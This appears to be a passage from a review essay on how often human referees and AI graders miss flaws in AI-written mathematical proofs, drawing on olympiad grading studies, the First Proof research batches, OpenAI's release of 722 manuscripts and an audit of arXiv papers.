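| Both | 0.96 | −0.01 | 76.5% |

The extra material made a large difference to the scores. Without it, o3 overscored the weakest proofs, those that experts scored from 0 to 2, by an average of 1.7 points. But in a similar test by Dekoninck and colleagues, where AI judges only had to say whether a proof was correct, a reference solution made little difference. It raised o3's agreement with the human verdicts from 83.1% to 85.9%, lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 85.4% to 82.7%, and left GPT-5's almost unchanged.

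These results are consistent if the reference material mainly helps a grader judge how far an incomplete proof got. A proof that deserves 1 point and receives 3 still fails, so this kind of over-scoring need not affect the verdict. Mahdavi and colleagues saw the same pattern when Gemini 2.5 Pro graded competition proofs. It was too generous to weak and partial solutions but separated scores of 5 and above from the rest fairly well. Part of the benefit of the reference material comes from knowing how the human graders divided the points. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a different marking scheme for the same problems, its scores moved further from the experts'.

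On IMO-ProofBench, the AI grader and the human experts most often disagreed about whether a failed proof was completely incorrect or had made partial progress. Luong and colleagues report correlations between the two sets of scores of 0.96 on the easier half of the problem set and 0.93 on the harder half, but these are based on each model's average over 30 problems, so errors on individual proofs largely cancel out. In a harder test, they asked models to assign one of four grades to each of 1,000 proofs, without reference solutions or marking guidelines. The best model matched the human grade only 54% of the time.

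### Oversights and errors in university mathematics

Gonzalez and colleagues tried to distinguish gaps from errors in their grading scale. A proof gets 0.9 if it fails to explain a true fact, which they call an oversight, and 0.75 if it contains a small, isolated error. The pass mark is 0.9, so only a proof with the oversight passes. Evaluators graded proofs in the fields where they publish, marked the location of every error, and gave a reason for each score. Where possible, two experts graded each problem, and a third settled disagreements. Experts passed 67.7% of the proofs.

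Two graders can notice the same gap in a proof and reach opposite verdicts, because whether it counts as an oversight or an error can depend on what they think the author meant. One QEDBench problem concerns a graph in which every set containing exactly half the points has many neighbours. The standard proof builds a series of sets that may contain more than half the points, so it has to pick a subset of the right size before using the assumption. A proof that skips this step gets 0.75 and fails, unless the author "clearly intends this step", in which case it gets 0.9 and passes.

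A failing score in QEDBench also does not always mean the proof is beyond repair. The general rubric describes a score of 0.75 as "correct with minor error". But Gonzalez and colleagues elsewhere describe proofs in this band as plausible arguments with subtle, fatal gaps. They give the example of a proof that confuses pointwise convergence, where a sequence of functions approaches its limit at each point separately, with uniform convergence, where it does so everywhere at a common rate. Some theorems need uniform convergence, and a proof that has only pointwise convergence may be impossible to repair.

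Nader and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of experts on advanced proofs. Three experts graded answers by five models to 11 graduate-level problems. Each model answered every problem twice, once directly and once after an instruction to reason step by step, which gave two sets of 55 answers. Cohen's kappa between the first two experts was 0.77 on the direct answers and 0.48 on the step-by-step answers.

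The fall in kappa from 0.77 to 0.48 between the first and second experts comes from a few answers. The experts accepted about a quarter of the answers in each set. If both members of a pair accept at that rate, a kappa of 0.77 corresponds to about 5 disagreements in 55 answers, and a kappa of 0.48 to about 11. For the other two pairs, kappa rose from 0.69 to 0.83 between the first and third experts and fell from 0.57 to 0.52 between the second and third. The average over the three pairs fell from 0.68 to 0.61.

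Length may explain some of the disagreement. Answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite averaged 3,976 words in the first set and 7,611 in the second, compared with 243 and 310 for GPT-5. The experts said they had trouble finding the main argument in Gemini's answers. But length cannot explain all of the disagreement, because the first and third experts agreed more on the longer answers.

Only some of the disagreements in GTBench are about whether a flaw exists. The experts first gave each answer 0, 0.5 or 1, and then each of them decided separately which answers to call correct, so two experts who both gave an answer 0.5 could still reach different verdicts. Nader and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to different views of partial credit. Kappa computed from the verdicts therefore does not measure how often one expert saw an error that another missed.

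### When an AI grader rejects a proof that experts accepted

Proofs that experts accepted but an AI grader rejected might contain flaws the experts missed. Luong and colleagues write that their AI grader "shows potential in identifying nuances that might be overlooked by human graders". They give no example, and the cases they describe in detail favour the human graders.

In one of these cases, a model had to prove an inequality about four positive numbers x, y, z and t, given that 2(x + y + z + t) is at least xyzt. It used the standard fact that x + y + z + t is at least four times the fourth root of xyzt. It then replaced the sum in the condition with this lower bound and concluded that eight times the fourth root of xyzt is at least xyzt. The step is invalid because knowing that 2(x + y + z + t) is at least as large as each of these two quantities doesn't show which of them is larger.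 If x = 20 and the other numbers are 1, the condition holds, but eight times the fourth root of xyzt is about 17, while xyzt is 20. The AI grader accepted the step, but the human grader gave the proof 0.

In another case, a geometry proof depended on a lemma that was false as written because it left out a condition. The AI grader gave the proof 0 because everything rested on the lemma. The human grader gave it 6, and Luong and colleagues side with the human, since the lemma is easy to prove with the missing condition added. The graders disagreed about how serious the flaw was, and the difference was large enough to decide whether the proof passed.

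Gonzalez and colleagues found that in complex analysis, several AI judges gave lower scores than the experts did. They attribute this to experts accepting standard steps without a written derivation, while AI judges penalise the omission. That is plausible for routine calculations. But their analysis treats the experts' scores as correct, so any proof that experts passed and an AI judge failed counts as an AI error. DeepSeek-V3 failed 12.3% of the proofs that experts had passed. The experts may have missed a flaw in some of these, and the only way to find out is to check each objection.

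### Flaws that every grader misses

Each of the five studies relies only on human graders' verdicts to establish which proofs are correct. If every grader overlooks a flaw, the study counts the proof as correct. This also distorts the evaluation of AI graders, because one that finds the flaw is marked wrong.

Adjudication does not catch a flawed proof that the first two graders both accept, because a third expert or a discussion is brought in only when they disagree.

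The design of these studies may also make shared mistakes more likely. Graders of the same proof usually read the same reference solution and follow the same marking scheme. If the scheme doesn't mention a special case, both graders may forget to check it. Ma and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write their schemes, and experts judged about 85% of those in the final set to be reasonable and of high quality. Reading the same hints also makes graders less independent. Ma and colleagues' graders could look at an AI-generated judgment of the proof, and most judges of the Open Proof Corpus saw AI-written summaries of possible issues.

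To estimate how many flawed proofs two graders both missed, researchers could take a random sample of the proofs both accepted and check each one much more thoroughly, for example by translating it into a formal language.

### The gold-medal proofs of 2025

The best-known grades for olympiad proofs by AI models came from two different arrangements. Google DeepMind sent its system's 2025 IMO solutions to the olympiad's coordinators, who mark contestants' work. According to the company's announcement, by Thang Luong and Edward Lockhart, the coordinators used the same criteria as for students and awarded 35 of 42 points. OpenAI instead had three former IMO medallists grade each of its model's proofs independently, then finalize the scores by unanimous agreement. Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced that its model had also earned 35 points. Each system got full marks on five problems and no points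 on the sixth.

The coordinators were in a better position to notice a subtle flaw than the graders whom OpenAI had chosen, though those graders had the relevant expertise. The coordinators worked for the olympiad, and they were marking hundreds of students' attempts at the same problems, so they knew where arguments tended to go wrong.

On the harder half of IMO-ProofBench, Luong and colleagues' experts gave Google's gold-medal model 65.7% of the available points. Many of its proofs were therefore incomplete or incorrect, so its work outside the olympiad still needed checking despite the medal. The olympiad proofs had a further safeguard because both companies published them and mathematicians had a reason to look for mistakes. The Open Proof Corpus is also public, but few people are likely to study any one of its 5,062 proofs as closely.

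## Refereeing of research-level proofs written by models

A research proof comes with no marking scheme, and only a few specialists may be able to judge it, whereas olympiad graders work from known solutions, on mathematics that many people can follow. First Proof tested AI systems on research problems three times in 2026 and changed how it obtained verdicts each time.

### The first batch

In February, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof*, shared ten questions from their own research and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. Anyone could spend a week on the questions with any AI system. The organisers then released their solutions but did not grade the attempts, leaving mathematicians to discuss them on a message board. According to Harvard FAS, some attempts were nearly impossible to check, and it was sometimes hard to tell how much of the work the AI had done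 alone.

OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems and posted its attempts on 14 February. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), published six days later, the company first thought its answer to Problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians. It still thought five other answers had a high chance of being correct, and said that several more were under review.

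OpenAI examined the attempts before posting them. For some problems its staff picked the best of several attempts, and for some they asked the model to expand parts of a proof after experts had commented. They also passed work between the model and ChatGPT for verification. The answer to Problem 2 was still wrongly accepted, whatever checks it received. Outsiders corrected this mistake within days, when many mathematicians were reading the attempts and the official solution was public.

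The experts whom Google DeepMind consulted about its research agent Aletheia disagreed on some of its answers. Problem 7, for which Aletheia produced two answers, shows how hard they could be to judge. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) classes one answer as valid and the other as invalid because of a well-hidden fatal error. Specialists in this area assume that the groups in question are linear, which is not true in general. A checker who does not know this convention can object to the assumption and never find the real error.

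*RMA* (2026), a study of a research agent, later reviewed solutions to the first batch under more controlled conditions. Each problem went to at least three mathematicians with expertise in its area. They saw the solutions in random order without the systems' names, worked independently, and could decline a problem outside their field. A split verdict counted as inconclusive.

This rule avoids presenting a two-to-one vote as a settled answer, but it leaves some correct proofs without a clear verdict. If three experts each independently fail 5% of correct proofs, this happens to about 14% of them. The rule also lets far fewer flawed proofs through, unless the experts tend to miss the same flaws.

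### The second batch

For the second batch, in June, the organisers ran the AI systems themselves and recruited 30 specialist referees. Nature reported that no earlier test had combined research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

The four systems were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times and check its work. The harnesses were ProofCouncil, from a team based mainly at ETH Zurich; Momus, from Princeton; and one from UCLA. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. ProofCouncil returned nothing on one problem because of a technical fault, so there were 39 solutions, each up to 12 pages long.

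In the grading described by Abouzaid and colleagues, the problems' authors suggested referees, who met at Harvard for two days. The editors replaced the systems' names with random animal names and gave each solution two or three referees, depending on how intricate it looked. Referees could ask each other mathematical questions but had to reach their own judgments. The editors then combined the recommendations into one of four journal-style verdicts, from "essentially flawless" to "reject".

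The rules put correctness first. Gilbert, who took part in the workshop that prepared the problems, had described a plan in *First Proof, Second Proof* under which the proofs "have to get citations correct". Under the final rules, a proof did not fail for bad citations alone, or for a flaw that the referee trusted a specialist to repair.

Five solutions were essentially flawless and 12 needed minor revisions, so 17 passed. Three needed major revisions, and the editors rejected the other 19.

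### How often the referees disagreed

*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* lists all 100 referee recommendations. On 30 of the 39 solutions, every referee chose the same one of the four verdicts. The other nine were:

| Problem and system | Referees | Editors | Apparent point of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, ProofCouncil | Flawless, minor | Minor | Wording and citations |
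| 1, UCLA | Flawless, minor, minor | Minor | Missing citations |
| 1, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Flawless, minor | Minor | Missing citations |
| 4, ProofCouncil | Major, reject | Reject | Value of an openly partial answer |
| 7, ProofCouncil | Flawless, flawless, minor | Flawless | Need for a mathematical correction |
| 7, UCLA | Minor, minor, major | Minor | Need for a correction, poor writing |
| 7, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Flawless, minor, minor | Flawless | Need for a mathematical correction |
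| 7, Momus | Flawless, minor, minor | Minor | Need for a mathematical correction |
| 8, ProofCouncil | Major, major, reject | Reject | Whether a gap could be filled |

The organisers' written summaries describe the referees of the UCLA and ChatGPT answers to Problem 1 as unanimous, which would reduce the count from nine to seven. Three of the nine cases concern only presentation and credit. No specialist in these cases passed a proof that another rejected outright.

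The referees disagreed about whether a solution should pass in only one case, the UCLA answer to Problem 7. Across the 39 solutions, 81 of the 83 pairs of referees who read the same solution (about 98%) agreed on pass or fail, and Cohen's kappa is about 0.95. Both figures are well above those from the olympiad and graduate-level studies. If the referees had worked independently, 98% agreement would mean that each gave a wrong verdict only about 1% of the time.

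The 1% figure is too favourable, because the referees did not work entirely independently. They shared a meeting and, according to the summaries, discussed the answers. The referees of ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 8 debated whether to reject it and spent a long time looking for ways to fill its gap. Such discussion may well improve the verdicts, but it makes agreement between referees weaker evidence that the verdicts are right.

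Some of the agreement was also easy to reach. Five of the 22 failed solutions were presented as incomplete, and two others gave the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question. All three specialists rejected ChatGPT's answer to Problem 5, which is better evidence of the referees' skill. That answer was presented as a complete proof but misquoted a known result at the crucial point, and Abouzaid and colleagues thought that a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error.

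Referees agreed much less about small flaws. For nine of the 17 solutions that passed, at least one referee asked for a mathematical correction. For eight of those nine, another referee asked for none. Referees asked for a mathematical correction or major revisions in only half of the 24 reports on these nine solutions. That share overstates how often a single referee reports such a problem, because it leaves out solutions where no referee reported one.

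Referees didn't necessarily miss every problem they left unreported. One referee of the UCLA answer to Problem 2 found a step unclear, but the step follows directly from a textbook formula. Other referees may have noticed a slip and thought it too small to mention. Referees also have more reason to report a flaw that invalidates a proof, so these figures are weak evidence of how often they would miss a fatal one. The figures do show that a panel can agree almost perfectly on which proofs pass while its members notice, or report, different problems in them.

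Answers could pass on the assumption that their flaws were repairable, but nobody tested the repairs, since the systems had one attempt and no chance to revise. *ProofCouncil* (2026), by the team behind that system, describes its six passes as correct "up to at most minor revisions", but for two of them, one referee had asked for a mathematical correction. The editors were also not fully consistent in choosing between the top two verdicts. The ChatGPT and Momus answers to Problem 7 received the same set of recommendations, but the editors called ChatGPT's essentially flawless and asked for minor revisions to Momus's.

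### Correct proofs that were hard to check

Referees often complained about proofs they passed. They rated both successful AI solutions to Problem 6 essentially flawless, but one referee found the arguments in the UCLA version so tangled and unmotivated that it was "quite difficult to check line-by-line". Another wrote that the ChatGPT version followed the human strategy with "the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". A reader can confirm each line of such a proof without seeing why the whole argument should work, and so has one less way to notice an error.

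Too much detail caused trouble, as did too little. The UCLA answer to Problem 1 proved statements that no mathematician would bother to prove, and was at times so pedantic that referees lost the train of thought. More generally, Abouzaid and colleagues report that the AI solutions tended to cover routine parts meticulously and pass quickly over the hardest steps. A referee with limited time therefore has to read many pages of correct but unimportant argument to reach the short passages on the hardest steps.

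Referees also had trouble checking answers that did not follow the conventions of mathematical writing. None of the answers to Problem 2, on geometry, included a figure, although mathematicians in that field need figures to judge whether a construction is correct. In its answer to Problem 9, ProofCouncil described some results from recent papers as "standard". It listed the papers in its bibliography but did not say which result came from which paper, so referees had to find out before they could check the steps.

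Referees sometimes had to decide what a proof meant before they could judge it. The UCLA answer to Problem 7 used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it. The referees took it to mean a condition from the problem statement, and the mathematics was correct on that reading. Their interpretation was reasonable, but it supplied a definition missing from the answer. The solution passed, although the referees agreed that it was not publishable as written.

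### Time, and knowledge of the human solution

The 30 referees produced 100 reports, a little over three each. With solutions of up to 12 pages, a typical referee had at most about 40 pages to judge at a two-day meeting. The referees had far more time per proof than the judges of the Open Proof Corpus, but less than a journal referee can take. One referee of ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 10 estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to fix all of its issues, so a referee who suspected a problem of that size had no time to check whether a repair worked.

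The referees had unusual help because they knew how a human had solved the problem. One wrote that ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 4 contained some of the ideas in the author's solution but not the most novel one. Another complained that the UCLA answer to Problem 2 cited related papers but not "mine". The missing paper was by Richard Schwartz, so he was evidently judging answers to a problem he had contributed.

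Knowing the human solution makes some errors much easier to catch. A referee who knows where the difficulty lies can go straight to that part of a new proof, and one who knows the correct answer can tell that an argument for the opposite conclusion is wrong before finding the error. Journal referees of a new result have neither advantage, so they would probably catch fewer flaws than First Proof's referees did. Knowing the human solution helps less when a model takes a different route, as ProofCouncil did in its essentially flawless answer to Problem 5.

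The human solution also affects how much of an answer referees expect. Problem 3 asks for which probabilities p a certain inequality about weighted random sums holds. The human solution proves the inequality only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2, and proved the inequality for two families of fractions, which include 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. All three referees passed this incomplete answer and considered it new, though a referee who required a full answer would have failed it.

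A mistake in the human solution could mislead every referee. The organisers had only one expert check each human solution, which is less scrutiny than any AI solution received. Comparing the human solution with several independent AI attempts gives some protection, because a correct proof of the opposite result would expose the mistake if referees took it seriously.

IMProofBench, a benchmark of research-level questions from the group behind ProofCouncil, relies even more on this kind of knowledge, because each question's author grades the answers. The author knows the problem better than almost anyone, but may be quicker to trust a proof that resembles the original and may have more trouble following a different approach. When the author is the only grader, there is also no second grade that could reveal a missed flaw.

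Blinding kept referees from knowing which system had written a solution, so they could not favour a company or a university. But they did know that a machine had written it, and one report on Problem 1 refers to the same referee's review of "another, similar, AI solution". Knowing this may have made referees more suspicious than they would be of a colleague's paper, which would lower the miss rate. The miss rate could be higher in ordinary refereeing, where an author may not disclose the use of AI.

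### The third batch

In October, 30 reviewers met for two days at Carnegie Mellon University to grade answers to ten new problems. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) reports that they again worked double blind, but scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. This removed an ambiguity from the second batch, where a verdict of "minor revisions" did not show whether the mathematics needed correcting. No referee had asked for a mathematical correction in five of the 12 solutions with that verdict.

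The other change in First Proof was to allow negative scores, down to −1, to encourage systems to give no answer instead of a wrong one. A blank answer scored zero.

| System | Solutions submitted | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 7 |
| MerLean | 10 | 4 |
| Siege | 5 | 3 |
| Humanize | 10 | 0 |

Only Siege, a workflow that Anthropic built on Claude Opus 5.5, left any problems blank. It skipped five, and referees judged two of its five answers incorrect. Humanize, which uses the open-weight model Kimi K3, answered every problem, and every answer contained major errors. Negative marks therefore did little to reduce the number of flawed proofs the referees had to read.

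The separate scores show that correctness and readability can differ widely. ProofCouncil solved nine problems, but a third of its answers had negative average scores for exposition. Its citations were adequate in seven cases, compared with four for GPT-6 Astra, the main model it was built on, so a system can apparently improve its citations without making its proofs easy to follow.

A drawback of averaging the referees' correctness scores is that, with the threshold at 0.5, a proof would pass if one of two referees gave it full marks and the other gave it zero. GPT-6 Astra's answer to a problem on geodesic boundaries passed with 0.67, so at least one referee gave it less than full marks. The average alone does not show whether that referee saw a small gap or doubted the proof. On each of two other problems, four of the five systems received full marks, so every referee of those eight solutions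 was satisfied.

Results from the two refereed batches are not directly comparable because the problems, systems and scoring scales differed. The longest permitted human proof also rose from eight pages to 12. In *From Solvers to Research*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluations should preserve the review history because a success rate may not show how people reached it. First Proof publishes its referee reports, the AI solutions and the systems' logs so that others can examine an average score or a disputed verdict.

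### Whether the accepted proofs have held up

OpenAI's answer to Problem 2 in the first batch is the clearest example of a solution that someone accepted and later withdrew, but no formal referee had passed it. The record for the two refereed batches is harder to interpret. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* still listed all 17 passes from the second batch in October, but it reproduced the published decisions without rechecking the proofs. The third batch's results were less than two months old in early December 2026, whereas the flaw in Kempe's proof went unnoticed for eleven years.

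The referees accepted 40 solutions and failed 44 across the two batches. Assuming they never failed a correct proof, about five of the 40 accepted solutions are flawed if they missed 10% of flawed proofs, and about one is if they missed 2%.

A thorough recheck of all 40 would help, but even if it found no flaws, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 7% of such acceptances are wrong. That bound assumes the 40 are independent, which they are not, because three of the four systems in the second batch relied mainly on the same OpenAI model and the 17 passes covered only seven problems.

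Mathematicians also have little reason to recheck these proofs. Each problem already has a human solution that other researchers can rely on, and six of those in the second batch come from papers in preparation.

Open problems give experts a stronger incentive to check a proof, because they may be able to publish the result. *ProofCouncil* describes an AI solution to an open problem that one of the paper's authors had submitted. The team sent it to three outside experts, who judged the results new and the argument "likely correct". The submitting author and those experts then verified most of the proof while preparing a follow-up publication.

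## Peer review and later correction of AI-assisted papers

First Proof's referees knew that AI had written every answer they read. Reviewers of ordinary submissions often do not know when a proof is AI-written, though such proofs now reach them regularly. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) ran a detector of AI-written text on papers from the preprint server arXiv. It flagged 0.2% of the proofs sampled from mathematics papers in January 2025. By August 2026 it flagged 17.6% of proofs in mathematics papers and 39.8% in computer science papers. The detector rarely flags human writing, but in a separate test it caught only about 40% of proofs by GPT-6 Astra, so it will miss a larger share of AI-written proofs as authors move to newer models.

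### AI-written papers in conference review

In 2025 the company Sakana AI submitted three papers written entirely by its AI Scientist system to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The organisers had agreed to the trial and told reviewers that some submissions might be machine-written. One paper scored high enough to be accepted, and Sakana withdrew it as planned. Sakana also reported that the system made citation mistakes, including crediting a well-known type of neural network to the wrong author. The trial is only loosely relevant to proofs, because the accepted paper was about experiments and workshops have lower acceptance standards than the main conference. Agents4Science, a conference held by Stanford researchers later that year, provides even weaker evidence about human graders, because AI systems did much of the reviewing as well as the writing.

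Fabricated references have passed review at main conferences too. In January 2026 GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, reported about 100 of them in some 50 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. Checking whether a cited paper exists takes a minute or two, so the reviewers probably missed these because they didn't check. Reviewers who skip the references may also skip steps in a proof, and a favourable review doesn't show which lines the reviewer checked.

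*Science or Slop?* (2026) reports that most ICLR 2026 submissions with a high share of AI-written text were rejected. Reviewers rejected most papers of every kind, so this does not show that they are good at catching bad AI work. Huang and colleagues report that year's acceptance rate as 39.6% for submissions with proofs and 34.2% for the rest.

Submissions with proofs also received higher average scores in every year from 2020 to 2026. They may be better papers, but the higher scores still give authors a reason to include a proof, and they can now generate one with a model with little effort. In learning theory, the share of submissions with proofs rose from 69% in 2024 to 78% in 2026.

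Reviewers may not check these added proofs closely. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) reports that the detection company Pangram flagged 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-generated. Readers can therefore no longer assume that several experts read a paper before a conference accepted it.

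### Flawed proofs in withdrawn ICLR papers

Reviewers caught some flawed proofs at ICLR 2026. Huang and colleagues tested an AI grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 17 proofs from withdrawn submissions in which reviewers had pointed out a flaw, and on 13 control proofs that reviewers had described as correct. They told the grader that every published proof has some defect and asked it to score the consequences from 0 to 10.

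| Severity score from GPT-5.6 Sol | 17 flawed proofs | 13 control proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.08 | 4.23 |
| Median | 8 | 4 |
| Score of 5 or more | 12 (71%) | 2 (15%) |

With a cutoff of 5, the AI grader missed 5 of the 17 flawed proofs, or 29%. Because the sample is small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 56%.

The test can't measure how often human reviewers miss flaws, because it includes a flawed proof only if a reviewer caught the flaw. The two control proofs with high scores might be false alarms or might contain flaws that the reviewers overlooked. The test is also not specific to AI-written mathematics, because Huang and colleagues selected the proofs based on reviewers' comments, regardless of who wrote the proofs.

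AI systems do much worse when they have to find the flaw in a whole paper. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) compared AI-written reviews with the comments that authors left when they withdrew their papers. The best of four systems identified the stated flaw in 16% of cases, and the simplest in 2%. Some of these failures are doubtful because the matching rule was strict. One author wrote only that Lemma 9 was flawed, and the AI review had criticised Lemma 9, but this did not count as a match. Under a looser rule that accepted similar criticisms, the figures rose to 26% and 5%.

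### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, grouped into 372 results on open problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). By Leech and colleagues' count, OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%.

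The results in OpenAI's manuscripts are at different stages of verification, according to the notes accompanying the files (as reported in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, 2026). The notes also warn that results without a formal proof may contain errors (as reported in Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes formal proofs for many results and a procedure for revising papers, but does not mention expert review of the other proofs before release.

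Someone still needs to confirm the formal statements for the 42% of results that have formal proofs, and the other 216 or so have only natural-language proofs.

The number of flawed results in the release also depends on the number of failed attempts. The model produced no published result for about 3,600 of the problems. If it wrote a complete but flawed proof for each of these, a check that missed only 1% of them would have let about 36 flawed results into the release. The real number could be much smaller, because the model may often have reported that it had no solution.

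OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a single sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. One of the three concerned Weil classes, a test case for the Hodge conjecture in geometry. That manuscript's file is dated 18 September, so the flaw may have gone unnoticed inside the company for nearly three weeks.

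An error in one manuscript can spread to others that depend on it. Leech and colleagues describe a 62-page paper whose main result is that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. That result depends on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. If each of the three proofs independently has a 90% chance of being correct, the chance that all three are correct is about 73%.

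OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts. 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) reports that the changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and an updated citation. A company spokesperson described this as the iterative process any research manuscript goes through. Leech and colleagues likewise consider such repairs normal in frontier mathematics. Their count on 10 October was still three withdrawals and 14 repairs, or 2.4% of the manuscripts. That figure mostly reflects how much people had managed to read in four days.

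*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an AI checker called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The main conclusions of all eleven papers survived revision.

Internal review therefore seems to miss repairable mistakes routinely. It is much less clear how often it misses fatal ones. No main conclusion failed in the eleven papers, but the failure rate among such papers could still be as high as about 24%. If the 722 manuscripts resemble these eleven, most of them contain mistakes that OpenAI had not corrected by 10 October.

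Later reading can also change opinions about a result's originality without casting doubt on the proof. After OpenAI published a paper constructing a group that lacks a certain property, Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge and some of his colleagues studied it as they would a paper written by a human. According to Scientific American, they found that its key step combined ideas from two papers published in 2016 and 2019.

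### The MathArena audit

MathArena, a project that evaluates AI models on mathematics, has searched for errors in the wider literature. Tim Gehrunger, one of the researchers, summarises the results in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). The team asked GPT-6.1 Sol to extract the main theorems of arXiv papers and look for explicit counterexamples, then verified each counterexample and classified it by severity.

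| Most serious finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Edge case: the intent is clear but the literal statement has a gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

arXiv posts papers without refereeing them, so these percentages do not measure how often referees miss errors. The audit also finds only false theorems, so it can miss any paper that gives an invalid argument for a true result. It would have missed the flaw in Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem, because the theorem is true and has no counterexample.

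The fall in major errors rests on small numbers: 39 papers with major errors in the earlier group and two in the later one. But chance alone is an unlikely explanation. If the rate had stayed at 5.9%, a sample of 137 papers would include two or fewer with major errors only about 1% of the time. Minor errors and edge cases also became less common.

### Why the reported error rate fell

Gehrunger thinks the fall is probably due to some authors now checking their drafts with AI and fixing what it finds. Many colleagues have told him that they do this and that it sometimes catches serious mistakes. He adds that part of the fall may have occurred because more of the recent work is partly AI-generated, and models may be worse at detecting errors in AI-generated arguments.

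Checking drafts with AI would improve the literature, but by less than an audit with the same model would suggest. Suppose that 12% of papers contain a major error and that a model can find half of these errors. An audit with that model reports 6%. If three-quarters of authors then use the model on their drafts and fix everything it finds, the audit reports only 1.5%. The true rate has fallen only to 7.5%, because the errors that the model cannot detect remain. An audit with a different kind of checker would give a better estimate.

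*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes a case in which such checks missed a serious error. A mathematician used GPT-6 Pro to draft a proof that two ways of constructing a basis, a set of building blocks for an algebraic object, give the same result. Codex, another OpenAI system, reviewed the proof, but OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error that invalidated the repaired proof.

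Some evidence suggests that flaws in AI-written arguments are harder to find. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, observes that models rarely make surface mistakes. A paper can read well and still contain a fundamental error that takes an expert a long time to find. Readers often treat careless algebra or confused notation as a sign of deeper errors, and fluent AI text has fewer such signs.

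Hidden flaws probably cannot explain the whole fall in errors found. Over a quarter of arXiv papers acknowledged AI use in August and September. If the audit had found nothing wrong in a quarter of the papers and errors at the old rates in the rest, the rate of major errors would have dropped to about 4.5%, but it dropped to 1.5%. About 52% of papers would have had no counterexample, but 61% had none. To explain the full drop in major errors, the audit would have to have missed every major error in about three-quarters of the papers. That is possible only if many more authors use AI than acknowledge it.

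Another possibility is that authors who work with AI now state fewer false theorems. The audit cannot separate this from the other explanations, because each would lead the model to report fewer counterexamples. Specialists could tell them apart by closely reading a random sample of the papers in which the model found none, including papers written with and without AI.

### The limits of human attention

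Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) that releases like OpenAI's will overwhelm the people who are supposed to check them. In 1979 they and Alan Perlis wrote that a theorem becomes accepted through a social process, in which mathematicians read it, criticise it and use its ideas elsewhere. Applying this to the 722 manuscripts, DeMillo and Lipton argue that producing a proof now takes almost no effort, while judging one takes as much scarce human attention as before. They conclude that with so many manuscripts, mathematicians cannot separate the valuable results from the rest.

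In First Proof's second batch, 30 specialists spent two days on 39 solutions of at most 12 pages each. At that rate, one pass through 722 manuscripts would take roughly 1,100 specialist-days. The true figure would be much higher, since one of the papers Leech and colleagues describe is 199 pages long. Few people are qualified to judge any given paper, and they have their own research to do.

DeMillo and Lipton want the producers of proofs to bear more of this burden. They propose that a company choose one important result, submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and send someone to explain the proof and answer questions. The society accepts all reasonable abstracts, so acceptance doesn't certify the proof, but a speaker who presents a flawed one risks their reputation. Companies reportedly now have selected experts look at manuscripts before release. DeMillo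 and Lipton object that these reviewers know where a paper comes from and what verdict is expected. Their worry is reasonable, since mathematicians read a proof less critically when they believe a colleague wrote it.

A talk would test whether someone understands the main idea, but it is a poor way to find a wrong sign on page 40. The proposal would lead to fewer missed errors mainly by reducing the number of papers, which would give specialists more time for each.

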